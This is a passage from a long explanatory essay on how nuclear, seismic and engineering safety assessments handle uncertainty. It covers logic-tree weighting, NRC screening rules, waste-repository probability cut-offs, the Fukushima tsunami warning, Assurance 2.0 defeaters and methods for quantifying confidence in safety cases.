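The ban on token weights makes sense because even a small weight can let one model dominate the mean. Suppose someone proposes a fourth model that gives 10⁻² per year, and the evaluators think it is indefensible but give it a 1% weight as a courtesy. That model adds 10⁻⁴ per year to the mean, nearly twice as much as the other three models together.

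At Level 4, however, a model can receive weight despite this rule. If two of three evaluators exclude C and the third gives it 60%, combining their trees equally gives C a weight of 20%. A model that most evaluators consider indefensible could then account for most of the risk. A Level 3 team would have to settle the disagreement before agreeing on a single tree.

### What does a weight of 20% mean?

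Ake and colleagues describe a weight as the team's relative confidence in a branch, and require the weights at each node to sum to one because the calculation treats them as probabilities. *Confidence in probabilistic risk assessment*, a paper in the philosophy of science, similarly describes a weight as the analyst's confidence that the model is correct. On that reading, weights that sum to one imply that one of the models considered must be correct, which leaves no probability for a model that nobody has built.

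When the evaluators exclude model C and rescale the weights, they shift C's 20% to A and B. That is right if they have refuted C and one of the three models had to be correct. Otherwise, some of the 20% belongs to models outside the tree, and the evaluators overstate their knowledge by using the rescaled mean.

OpenQuake's *Logic trees*, a manual page for earthquake hazard software, dates the debate over the meaning of weights to 2005. Bommer and Scherbaum joined it in 2008, questioning whether the branches of real trees are mutually exclusive or collectively exhaustive. Overlap between models can also distort the result. With equal weights, models A, B and C have a mean of 8.0 × 10⁻⁵. If another group publishes a near copy of A and the evaluators weight all four models equally, the mean drops to about 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, although nobody has learned anything new about the plant.

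Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, argues that models are never true, but some are better than others. On this view, a weight is the probability that a model is the best of those considered. Only one can be the best, so the weights can sum to one even if the list is incomplete.

This justifies the arithmetic but changes what the mean represents. On Musson's reading, 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ is an estimate of what the best available model would give, and that model may still be badly wrong. If the true frequency were 10⁻³ per year, C would be the best of the three models and would still understate the risk by a factor of five. A regulator therefore needs some further reason to believe that the best available model is close to the truth.

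Other researchers have tried to represent the missing models. In *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, Taroni, Marzocchi and Selva (2014) argue that logic trees have conceptual and practical drawbacks and compare them with an "ensemble model". *Comprehensive Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment in the Makran Subduction Zone* (2020) applies the ensemble approach to tsunamis. It assumes that the real uncertainty is wider than the tree shows and treats the branches as an unbiased sample from a larger distribution. It models that larger distribution with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between zero and one.

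A beta distribution fitted to the weighted mean and spread of models A, B and C gives about a 5% chance of frequencies above 2 × 10⁻⁴, which the tree treats as impossible. But the mean is still 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, so a regulator who compares only means would reach the same verdict. The approach also depends on the models being an unbiased sample. If all three groups of modellers overlooked the same way for the plant to fail, the beta distribution is centred in the wrong place.

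*Physics-Based Seismic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (2026) proposes a more direct way to deal with bias. It adds a trust value to the usual weighted estimate to show how far a decision-maker can rely on that estimate. It also gives each model a distribution for its departure from physical reality and estimates how the bias changes with earthquake magnitude. This could correct an error that the models share, but only if observations reveal it.

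### Average the models or report them separately?

The best argument for averaging is that someone has to weight the models anyway. A regulator who receives three frequencies without weights must still decide how much weight to give C, and may not record why. Relying on one preferred model gives every rival a weight of zero, though people rarely believe the rivals deserve none.

Averaging also accounts for combinations of doubts, including unrelated doubts that Stage E can miss, because a logic tree covers every combination of branches. Ake and colleagues warn evaluators against dropping branches that seem unimportant, since branches with little effect in isolation may have a noticeable effect together.

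Reporting each model's result shows the disagreement that the mean hides. None of the three models gives the mean value of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵. Two results are within the limit and the third, from model C, is four times the limit. From these separate results, the regulator can see that the verdict depends on whether C is right, and where more research would help. The grid study kept the analytical model at a weight of 0.40 as an independent check on the physics-based one, but much of that check's value is lost if readers see only the average and can't compare the two results.

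It is also unclear whether a precise mean deserves much trust. *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?* (Mulargia, Stark and Geller, 2017) argues that objective testing has never validated the method and that its assumptions conflict with earthquake physics. If this is right, neither weighting the models carefully nor reporting them separately would repair them.

Analysts can report both the mean and the results of individual models. Brothers (2005), reviewing a draft NRC study that used expert judgement to estimate how often reactors lose their coolant, described several ways of combining the judgements and recommended sensitivity analysis. SSHAC studies already produce separate hazard curves for individual branches, and charts that show both the result and the weight of each branch. The mean does little harm if every admitted model leads to the same verdict, but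 if the verdict depends on one model, as it does on C here, the regulator should see that model's result separately and examine the reasons for admitting it more closely than its exact weight.

Observations can sometimes help. *Can damage observations from the 2019 Le Teil (France) earthquake challenge ESHM20* (2024) uses damage from that earthquake to test the European hazard and risk models, and describes an earlier proposal for dropping branches from a tree and reweighting the rest. Reactor analysts have much less data. Even model C predicts only one case of core damage in 5,000 years of operation, so a long record without an accident would barely distinguish it from A. A reviewer checking the decision to admit or exclude C therefore has to rely mainly on the evaluators' written reasons.

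## Does an uncertainty have to be listed and documented before it counts?

Under the NRC's rules, the answer depends on whether anyone knows that the PRA has left something out. Drouin and colleagues let the analyst either add a known omission to the PRA or show by screening that it cannot matter. Neither is possible for an omission that no one has recognised.

The plant owner must document any known model uncertainty. The ASME/ANS standard requires analysts to identify and document the sources of model uncertainty in each technical part of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). An owner who submits an application must also describe the relevant sources and their effect on the results, and explain why any part of the plant's PRA was left out. NRC staff check whether the owner has found all the sources in the PRA and can ask for more information. If the application needs a part that the PRA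 lacks and the owner does not justify the gap, the staff will probably reject the submission as a risk-informed application.

The staff make this check by comparing a PRA with what the decision requires, so they can see, for example, that it has no earthquake analysis. This comparison can't reveal a hazard that is missing from the PRA, the standard and their own experience. The 2007 draft by Drouin and colleagues quotes an NRC guide that calls for a full understanding of uncertainties, including those not accounted for in the results, which no list can fully provide.

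### Screening a known omission

Suppose an owner wants to keep a diesel generator out of service for longer, but the plant's PRA has no flood analysis. The owner can add the analysis, narrow the request so that floods do not affect it, or show that floods are too unimportant to change the decision. Drouin and colleagues call this last option screening.

Qualitative screening needs no calculation of risk. They accept grounds such as these:

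- The hazard cannot occur near enough to affect the plant, like an avalanche in a desert.
- It would neither shut the reactor down nor damage equipment needed in an accident.
- It would not lead to core damage within the period studied, typically 24 hours, or afterwards, even if nobody took emergency measures.
- The PRA already covers it under another hazard.

The owner has to make the argument separately for full power and for shutdown, and someone who knows the layout should confirm it by walking through the plant. The owner may not assume that operators will correct problems. The owner also may not dismiss the hazard on the grounds that the plant was designed for it. Drouin and colleagues reject that reasoning because a plant that meets its design basis, the set of conditions its designers had to allow for, can still have a core damage frequency too high to ignore.

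Quantitative screening comes in three forms. A fire in a room full of electrical equipment illustrates the differences.

| Type of analysis | What the analyst assumes about the fire | What NRC staff look for |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding | Fires occur at the maximum frequency, each destroys everything in the room, and nothing puts it out | Whether both the outcome and its likelihood are worst cases |
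| Conservative | Some assumptions are pessimistic and the rest are realistic | Whether a more severe outcome has been overlooked |
| Realistic | Best estimates throughout, in as much detail as the test requires | Whether the analysis is as realistic as the screening test demands |

Owners can start with the crudest version and refine it only if the hazard fails the test.

A bounding analysis must include the "worst credible outcome", the known possible outcome with the greatest effect on the risk measure. Specialists again decide what is credible, so the worst case is the worst one they already take seriously. In the source's example, an analyst who studies only pipe breaks between 8 and 24 inches wide has not bounded the risk if a smaller or larger break could be worse.

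They also give numerical tests. An initiating event can be dropped if it meets any row of this table.

| Mean frequency per reactor-year | Share of the core damage frequency from internal events | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Less than 10% | Core damage would require at least two independent sets of safety equipment to fail as well |
| Below 10⁻⁷ | Less than 1% | The event does not damage the core directly or open a path around the containment |
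| Below 10⁻⁸ | No test | None |

The accident sequences an analyst drops should each contribute less than 1% of the core damage frequency for the hazard being analyzed, and together less than 5%. Without the 5% limit, an analyst could divide one sequence that contributes 15% into thirty variants of 0.5% each and drop them all.

For floods and other external hazards, the analyst must also check smaller, more frequent events. A plant may be safe from the largest flood its designers considered because that flood is so rare, but the analyst cannot screen out floods if a hundred-year flood could cause too much core damage. A hazard that was screened out may also need to be reconsidered when the plant changes. For example, an owner may have dismissed tornadoes because barriers protect the plant from flying debris, but that reason fails if workers move a barrier during maintenance.

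If an omission turns out to be significant and the NRC has endorsed a standard for modelling it, the owner must build the model or narrow the request. If there is no endorsed standard, the owner may submit the rough screening result instead. The least understood hazards can therefore get the roughest analysis, which is cautious only if nobody has missed a worse outcome.

### Waste repositories list everything and then cut the list

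Designers of underground nuclear waste repositories have gone furthest in listing uncertainties, partly because they cannot test a repository over its lifetime. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Management of Uncertainty in Safety Cases and the Role of Risk* (2004), a workshop proceedings, describes assessments covering periods from several thousand to a million years. Analysts catalogue the features (such as a fault in the rock), events (such as an earthquake) and processes (such as the slow corrosion of a waste container) that could affect the site, and give a reason for including or excluding each one.

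American law sets a probability cut-off for Yucca Mountain, a proposed repository in Nevada. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010) bars the applicant, the Department of Energy, from considering anything with an estimated chance below one in 100,000,000 per year when it shows compliance with the main safety standards. An earlier version, the NRC's *Limits on performance assessments*, set the limit at one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years, which is the same average rate. A later copy at FindLaw extends the assessment through the "period of geologic stability", which the regulations end at a million years. Over that time, an event just below the cut-off would have about a 1% chance of happening.

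Under the matching standard from the Environmental Protection Agency, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the department must consider more probable events, but it can leave out those that would not significantly change the results. The main standards cover events with a chance between one in 100,000 and one in 100,000,000 per year, but the standards for groundwater and human intrusion do not.

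Listing an uncertainty is therefore not enough to make it count. Geologists might document an event thoroughly and agree that it would be disastrous, but the law would still exclude it if its estimated frequency were too low. The exclusion is mandatory, so even a cautious applicant could not choose to include the event. This rule sets a clear cutoff, but it makes the decision depend heavily on the estimate. The department put the chance of magma cutting through the repository at about 1.7 in 100,000,000 per year, so volcanoes stayed in the assessment. They would have been excluded if the estimate had been half as large.

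The cut-off also requires an estimate of the event's frequency. If specialists cannot agree on even a rough estimate, they cannot determine whether the event falls above or below the cut-off.

Other countries rely less on such numbers. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that some require an explicit calculation of long-term risk and others do not. It adds that no nuclear power plant had been licensed on a probabilistic assessment alone. The Agency expects a safety case to concentrate on how the repository is expected to evolve and to give less emphasis to unlikely events. At each stage of development, the case should also describe the remaining uncertainties and the prospects for reducing them, so the list serves as a plan for further research as well as a record of what the applicant has dismissed.

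American reactor regulation may move towards firmer cut-offs. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments focus on credible, realistic risks. The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would define events within and beyond the design basis, and draft guidance would use thresholds to sort events into these categories. The rule would also no longer require every applicant to analyse the ejection or dropping of a control rod, and would let applicants propose a different accident instead. Clear thresholds would make decisions more predictable, but would also make it more important to estimate event frequencies correctly.

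### Should only listed doubts count?

The argument for requiring a list is strongest when the objection is that every PRA misses something. This is true of every plant, so a regulator can't use it to distinguish one application from another. Refusing a change also relies on the same incomplete knowledge, because the regulator is deciding that the plant should stay as it is. If the objection were enough to prevent an approval, it could also block changes that would improve safety.

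People can investigate a doubt when it is specific. If an engineer writes that water could reach the switchgear through a cable duct, a colleague can inspect the duct, an analyst can calculate the consequences, and a reviewer can check years later whether the owner had good reason to dismiss the problem.

But a documentation rule can put the most thorough owners at a disadvantage. Suppose two owners run identical plants. One spends a year looking for weaknesses and finds forty, while the other spends a month and finds ten. The first owner has to justify forty entries, and its plant looks more doubtful. Generic lists narrow the difference because both owners have to answer the same standard questions, but they don't cover doubts that depend on the details of one site.

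A short list can also be mistaken for a safe plant. How reassuring it is depends on how likely the search was to find a problem. Suppose there is initially a 30% chance that a PRA omits something serious. If the team finds nothing, and its search would have caught 90% of such omissions, the chance falls to about 4%:

(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.04

If the search would have caught only 20% of them, the chance is still about 26%. Yet both teams would submit the same empty list. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody could measure them precisely for a real plant. But they suggest that owners should document how they searched as well as what they found, so that a reviewer can tell a thorough search from a perfunctory one.

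The experts who compile the lists may be better at identifying some kinds of uncertainty than others. The 2012 NRC and EPRI workshop described 78 of its 133 issues in detail, and classed only six of the 78 as completeness uncertainty. Participants ranked three of the six high, and two of those concerned benefits the PRA had left out, such as operators restoring a lost function. Including these benefits would normally lower the estimated risk. None of the six concerned earthquakes, and the participants classed fires and floods caused by earthquakes as model uncertainty, with a significance of "medium-unknown". Missing items are harder to name than questionable ones, so the small number of completeness issues is weak evidence that PRAs are complete.

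A different search method might find different gaps. NRC staff are investigating one called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for digital safety systems, according to an NRC page. Analysts use it to look for control actions that would be unsafe in a particular situation, even if every component works as designed. An analyst who starts from lists of component failures could miss these.

The most serious objection is that the people who decide which doubts are credible may share the assumptions that a doubt challenges. An outsider can document a doubt, but it does not count until relevant experts call it credible. This requirement protects the process from baseless claims, but it also means that documenting a doubt will not make it count if the profession is inclined to dismiss it.

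### What an unlisted doubt can do

An uncertainty might count by lowering a safety requirement, raising one or blocking approval. The case for requiring it to be listed is different for each, and much of the disagreement comes from treating all three as the same.

An owner should not be able to lower a requirement by claiming that the PRA is pessimistic without saying where. This is consistent with NRC practice. When the calculated risk clearly exceeds the guideline and the owner believes the PRA is too conservative, Drouin and colleagues expect the owner to identify the conservative parts and recalculate them realistically, rather than just assert that the true risk is lower.

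Unlisted uncertainties raise requirements in other ways besides safety margins. Suppose an accident requires operators to make three mistakes, each with a probability of one in 1,000. If the mistakes were independent, the combined probability would be 10⁻⁹. Drouin and colleagues recommend that analysts screening such accidents use a combined probability of at least 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times higher. They explain that the mistakes may be connected in ways the analyst has not modelled, for instance because an operator falls ill. The analyst has to study these connections in detail before using a lower figure to dismiss an accident.

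The rule reverses the usual burden. The connection affects the estimate even if nobody has listed it, and the owner has to do the work to remove its effect. The rule avoids the objection to unlimited doubt because the NRC fixes the amount in advance and applies it to everyone. A reviewer cannot raise one plant's minimum just because they feel uneasy about it.

To have grounds for rejection, a reviewer must point to a specific omission, such as the lack of a flood analysis in the PRA when floods matter to the application. Saying only that the list must be incomplete is not enough. Once the reviewer identifies the omission, the owner must model floods or justify leaving them out, and the staff can reject the application if the justification is poor. The reviewer does not have to supply an alternative flood model, so this test is easier to meet than the Stage E test for a rival model, which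 requires a credible alternative.

The difference is reasonable because a PRA that includes a hazard assigns it at least some risk, whereas one that omits it assigns none. If the critic had to supply a full model of the missing hazard, the hazard's estimated risk would stay at zero until someone built one.

### The Fukushima tsunami

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from Japan's electricity grid. The emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site to about 14 to 15 metres above sea level, and the four worst-hit reactors stood at only 10 metres. The water disabled generators and switchgear across the site, leaving only one diesel generator working, at Unit 6, and three reactors melted down.

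The plant's original design allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on the height of the 1960 Chilean tsunami at a nearby port. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised its estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. That method used the historical record to decide where large earthquakes could start, and the record included no great tsunami earthquake in the trench directly off Fukushima.

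But the danger had been documented. In July 2002, the Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion warned that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along that trench. It put the chance over the next 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch. Geologists had also found sand left far inland by a tsunami in 869. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers used the government's assessment to calculate that a tsunami at the plant could reach 15.7 metres.

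TEPCO's managers doubted the assessment and asked the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further. They left the plant's defences unchanged in the meantime. TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

A rule that counted every documented doubt would have helped here. The government had published the hazard, and TEPCO had a calculation of its effect on the site. The doubt did not enter the design basis because TEPCO did not consider it credible enough to act on. The accepted method worked much like what the NRC calls a consensus model, since following it gave TEPCO a reason not to adopt the alternative. TEPCO also referred the dispute to the society that had published the method, and that society's tsunami committee included power company employees.

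The NRC's numerical tests did not apply in Japan, but they show roughly how much doubt TEPCO would have needed to dismiss the warning. A 6% chance over 30 years is about 0.002 per year. If only one such earthquake in ten flooded the reactors, the frequency would be 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year. One of the NRC's tests for dismissing an external hazard requires a frequency below 10⁻⁵ per year and a less than one in ten chance that the hazard damages the core. To get below 10⁻⁵, TEPCO would have needed to be more than 95% confident that the government's assessment was wrong. The second condition would have failed too, because a flood that high would disable nearly all the power supplies.

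The warning looks clearer in hindsight than it did in 2008, and Japanese courts have disagreed about it. In 2022, the Tokyo District Court found the assessment reliable enough that TEPCO's directors should have acted, and ordered four of them to pay damages to the company. The Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling in 2025. Legal liability has a stricter standard than prudence, but if judges with years of evidence cannot agree on whether a doubt was credible, credibility is an unreliable test for deciding whether to protect a plant. TEPCO could have made its electrical rooms watertight while experts were still debating the assessment.

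The earthquake that struck was much larger than the one in the government's assessment, and hardly any seismologist had expected a magnitude 9.0 earthquake in that trench, so in that sense it was unlisted. But a plant protected against the listed 15.7-metre wave might well have kept some of its power. An analyst who asks what would happen if water reached the switchgear, however it got there, can prepare for some causes that nobody has listed.

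## How does a safety case deal with doubts about its own argument?

Engineers can deal with every hazard on their list and still have a bad safety case. They may have tested the wrong version of the software, or drawn a conclusion that the test results do not support. Engineers used to mix their answers to such doubts about the argument into the safety argument itself.

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues argued in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011) that safety arguments had become long and rambling because writers included anything that might bear on safety, which made it hard for reviewers to see what was missing. They proposed two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system, its hazards and the measures that control them. The confidence argument gives the reasons to believe the safety argument.

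An "assurance deficit" is any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence in a safety argument. Every argument has some, so the developers have to find them and decide which ones they can tolerate. They check each connection the argument asserts, whether between smaller claims and a larger one, between the argument and background information such as a hazard list, or between a piece of evidence and a claim. For each connection, the confidence argument gives reasons to believe it, shows that the developers have looked for deficits, and explains why the remaining ones are acceptable.

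### From test results to a verdict

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate their method with a hypothetical insulin pump. Suppose its developers claim that the software always returns a dose when the patient requests one, and cite passed tests as evidence.

The tests could mislead in several ways. They might not capture the requirement, or might exercise only part of the code. The reference used to judge whether each result is correct might be faulty. The testers might have departed from the procedure or tested another version of the software, and the results might have been corrupted before anyone analysed them. Some of these problems make the results untrustworthy. Others, which are usually harder to rule out, leave the results sound but mean that they do not support this particular claim.

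Suppose the developers rule out all of these problems but notice that nobody has analysed the code for infinite loops, which would stop the software from ever returning a dose. To judge this deficit, they ask how likely the missing analysis would be to find a loop, and how much finding one would weaken the rest of the safety argument. A separate timer that restarts stalled software, for example, would reduce that effect. In Hawkins and colleagues' template, a reassuring answer to either question is enough.

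If neither answer is reassuring, the developers can change the design, for instance by adding a hardware backup, or restrict how patients use the pump. They can also add independent evidence to the safety argument, or strengthen the confidence argument, for instance by testing more of the code. The effort should be proportionate to the risk the deficit poses.

Developers could answer the first question too easily. In the pump example, one deficit is that patients may have altered their pumps, so that the design documents no longer describe them. Hawkins and colleagues argue that patients are generally considered responsible and that nobody has reported tampering. A lack of reports means little unless someone would have noticed and reported tampering. Their better reason is that the pump's own checks would probably detect an alteration and raise an alarm.

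They also recommend checking whether separate lines of argument share a deficit. If testers and analysts worked from the same mistaken requirement, their agreement is much less reassuring than it looks.

### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) assess a safety case from three perspectives. The positive perspective covers how well the evidence and reasoning support the main claim. The negative perspective covers the objections people raised and how the developers answered them. The third covers residual doubts, which the developers could not eliminate and propose to accept.

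From the positive perspective, the smaller claims should together imply the larger one wherever possible. Bloomfield and Rushby dislike inductive steps, in which the smaller claims only suggest the larger one, because each contains an unstated doubt. They usually add a "side-claim" that makes the smaller claims imply the larger one. If engineers argue that a system is safe because they have controlled each hazard, the side-claim is that they have found all the hazards and considered them in combination.

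In the earlier example of an aircraft with a fourth mode that nobody had considered, a side-claim would give reviewers a specific statement to challenge, though it would not reveal the mode. The side-claim also needs its own evidence, typically that a competent team diligently applied an accepted method of hazard analysis.

Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what the evidence measures from what it means. During the Second World War, American statisticians received data on damage to returning aircraft, which had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The data came only from aircraft that had survived, so it showed where an aircraft could be hit and still return. Aircraft with heavy engine damage had not come back, which was a reason to armour the engines even though the fuselage had more holes per square foot in the data.

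They judge the weight of evidence by how much it changes confidence in the claim. One simple measure is:

weight = (confidence with the evidence) − (confidence without it)

If engineers were 90% confident before a test and 92% confident afterwards, the test added only two percentage points. Evidence is most useful when it would be surprising if the claim were false. After a thousand passed tests, another pass is no surprise, so engineers may learn more from static analysis, which examines the code without running it.

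From the negative perspective, developers and reviewers look for defeaters, which can begin as vague suspicions that something is wrong with a claim. Once someone attaches a defeater to a claim, the accompanying software marks that claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported. If an investigation shows that the suspicion is mistaken, the developers can record why, so that later reviewers with the same worry can find the answer. If the suspicion is correct, the developers must change the argument or the system, or accept the problem as a residual doubt.

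Assurance 2.0 addresses weak doubts earlier than the NRC does. Even the engineer's hunch about the diesels' fuel supply would leave part of the argument unsupported until someone looked into it.

But the hunch might not count for long, because Bloomfield and Rushby let developers mark a defeater as addressed once they are satisfied with the answer and have explained it. Bloomfield and Rushby allow this because they find it tedious to refute every defeater fully. How much a doubt counts therefore depends heavily on who may close it. Evaluators can reopen the question by raising a defeater of their own. If the two sides still disagree, each can develop its own argument about the defeater.

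### Can anyone know that no serious doubt remains?

Bloomfield and Rushby require the justification for using a system to be indefeasible, a term from the philosophy of knowledge. This means the developers must have considered and countered objections so thoroughly that they are confident no credible doubt or new information would change the decision.

If we read this standard literally, nobody could know that a case meets it, because nobody can inspect information that does not yet exist. Bloomfield and Rushby even write that a case no longer meets the standard when there may be doubts that nobody knows about, and such doubts are always possible.

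Bloomfield and Rushby accept that engineers cannot know they have found every hazard, so they ask for confidence instead of certainty. When an argument covers all the listed hazards, engineers can say of the system only that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe". Evaluators judge how confident they can be that the case meets the standard, partly by examining how the developers searched for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this with hazard analysis, which engineers judge by the method's record and the team's diligence rather than by the number of hazards found. Developers can also use the standard to decide when to stop looking.

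This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the standard weaker than the word "indefeasible" suggests, because a diligent team could meet it and still be wrong. The word "credible" also causes the same problem here as in nuclear regulation. In 2008, TEPCO's managers could have called a safety case for Fukushima indefeasible because they did not find the government's earthquake assessment convincing. Assurance 2.0 would at least have let a reviewer attach the assessment to the claim that the site was safe from tsunamis. The managers would then have had to explain in writing why the claim still held.

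### Which doubts may remain?

Bloomfield and Rushby estimate the risk from each residual doubt by multiplying the likelihood that the doubt is justified and causes a failure by the severity of that failure. They then compare this risk with a threshold.

| Level of doubt | Risk | What the developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt exceeds the threshold | Eliminate the doubt or reduce its risk |
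| Minor | One is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Keep the combined risk below the threshold |
| Negligible | Even many together stay below the threshold | Record the doubt and accept it |

For example, engineers may design a system to survive two faults because experience suggests it will never meet more. A third fault remains possible, but they can estimate how likely it is and what it would do. Doubts also arise in software, where static analysis often raises alarms it cannot resolve and people have to decide which are false. Each of those decisions may be wrong, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten such doubts might be acceptable but a hundred would not.

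A doubt may remain if its risk is small and someone has consciously accepted and recorded that risk. The exception is a suspicion that a step in the reasoning is wrong, which the developers must investigate and remove because the consequences could be serious.

Adding up the minor doubts also accounts for the combined effect of unrelated ones, which the NRC's Stage E can miss. But the classification needs risk estimates that may be hard to produce. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the consequences of a wrongly dismissed software alarm are very hard to determine. For now, they leave the risks and the threshold to expert review.

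### Putting numbers on confidence

Suppose a claim is true if five subclaims are all true, and the engineers are 95% confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, the engineers should multiply:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Assessors who do not know whether the subclaims are independent can add up their doubts about each one instead of multiplying their confidence levels. If five subclaims each carry 5% doubt, the total doubt is at most 25%, so confidence in the claim should be at least 75%. Bloomfield and Rushby describe both calculations and expect a good estimate to fall between the two results.

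If a claim rests on five subclaims and engineers are 95% confident in each, their confidence in the claim depends on how the doubts overlap. It is 77% if the doubts are independent and 75% if no two subclaims can be false together. If all five subclaims depend on the same operating system and would be false only together, it is 95%. The engineers also need a side-claim that the five subclaims are sufficient. If they are 95% confident in that too, the 77% and 75% figures fall to 74% and 70%.

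Confidence falls quickly as an argument grows. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument with four levels, in which each claim needs three subclaims and a side-claim. If every claim at the bottom has 99% confidence, multiplying these confidences gives only 7% for the top claim, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% leaves no confidence at all. Yet modern airliners, whose safety arguments are large, have a very good safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that their general-purpose calculation ignores features such as backup systems, and controllers that correct a small error within a few cycles. They use the numbers to find weak parts of an argument and compare alternatives, and leave the final decision to human judgement.

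Other researchers have proposed more elaborate calculations. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods. Five used Bayesian networks, which pass probabilities along a diagram of connected claims. Six used theories that represent uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief, and one used weighted averages. They tried to reproduce each method's published example, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. Nine methods gave implausible results, and the other three had no published example that suited the test.

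In one method, an analyst's confidence that the hazard list was complete had almost no effect on the result. In the published example, 85% confidence in completeness led to 89% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut the 85% to 0.1%, the result fell only to 86%. Someone who thinks the hazard list is almost certainly incomplete has little reason to be 86% confident in a safety argument built on it.

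Another method could hide bad evidence. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an argument covering 21 hazards, and it scored the sufficiency of the safety claim at 0.80. When they made the evidence for one hazard very poor, the score fell only to 0.77. They then described nineteen of the other hazards as one hazard, without changing the system or how well it was controlled, and the score fell to 0.08.

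These tests show that the methods can fail, but not how often they would fail in ordinary use. Graydon and Holloway argue that whoever proposes a method has to show that it works, and they found little evidence that proposers had done so. Supporters of one method had tested it on 31 master's students, and supporters of another had surveyed 21 safety experts after giving them a presentation. The other ten methods had no empirical assessment.

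Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods failed because they used a single number to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. They calculate confidence only after people have judged the argument sound. Their multiplication rule also avoids the first failure, since 0.1% confidence in the hazard list would limit confidence in safety to 0.1%.

Bloomfield and Rushby's method does not clearly prevent confidence from depending on how finely an analyst divides the hazards. If an analyst splits one hazard into nineteen and stays 95% confident about each, multiplying these figures lowers overall confidence from 95% to 38%, although the system has not changed. The analyst would have to raise the individual figures to compensate. Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet tried their method on Graydon and Holloway's examples, but planned to once their tools were complete.

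Barrett and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an AI system in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They found that confidence was still hard to quantify, but that trying to quantify it could improve the case. They proposed replacing a panel of human experts with language models to make the estimates more reproducible. That would help if the problem is that experts give different answers, but reproducible estimates can still be wrong.

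### What practitioners do

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on cases for real systems. The participants had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance, in industries including cars, aviation, defence and nuclear power. Two analysts independently labelled the topics in each transcript, then met to discuss their disagreements.

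| Way of gaining confidence | Participants who reported it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Separate confidence arguments | 3 |
| Assurance 2.0 | 2 at most |

Only two participants had used a quantitative method on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of such methods. Some feared that managers or regulators would trust a number with no sound basis. Others did not know where the inputs would come from. One recent method needs four numbers for each item at the bottom of an argument and three for each claim above, so a case with 500 items would need more than 1,500 judgements.

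The sample is small, and Diemert and colleagues recruited it from their own professional networks. Diemert had already published work on using defeaters in real cases, so the figure of 12 out of 19 may overstate how common defeaters are in the industry. Most of the opinions about numbers also came from people who had never used them in practice.

Participants generally found defeaters valuable but had no clear rule for when to stop looking for them. Some worried that leaving resolved defeaters in the case would invite unfair criticism from readers unfamiliar with the method. That gives developers a reason to delete the resolved defeaters, which would show reviewers how thoroughly the developers had searched.

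### Do safety cases look for faults or for reassurance?

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that the case should have identified the danger. He found that the people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over thirty years, so they treated it as paperwork and looked for documents to confirm that assumption.

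Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, argued in 2011 that the safety case format encourages bias, because people whose task is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to overlook or explain away evidence that it is not. She recommended that safety engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases improve safety.

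Bloomfield and Rushby intend defeaters to guard against this bias. Developers still argue for a positive claim, but they must also attack it and record the attacks. A related method, eliminative argumentation, is closer to Leveson's advice. Its users start from reasons why the system might be unsafe and try to refute each one.

A participant interviewed by Diemert and colleagues said that when an organisation that already wrote safety cases began to look for doubts in this way, it found about 25 problems that its earlier cases had missed, about a dozen of which were not easy to fix. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that a deliberate search can find faults that people miss when they only build a positive argument.

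Writing doubts down is not enough, however. According to the Nimrod Review, the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards in its analysis open and about 30% unclassified, yet the customer accepted the work as complete. Under Assurance 2.0, every unresolved hazard would have left the main claim unsupported. This rule protects people only if whoever approves the system refuses to accept an unsupported claim. Only six of the 19 practitioners said they had used a confidence assessment to help decide whether to put a system into service.

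## How much risk does the chance that the argument is wrong add?

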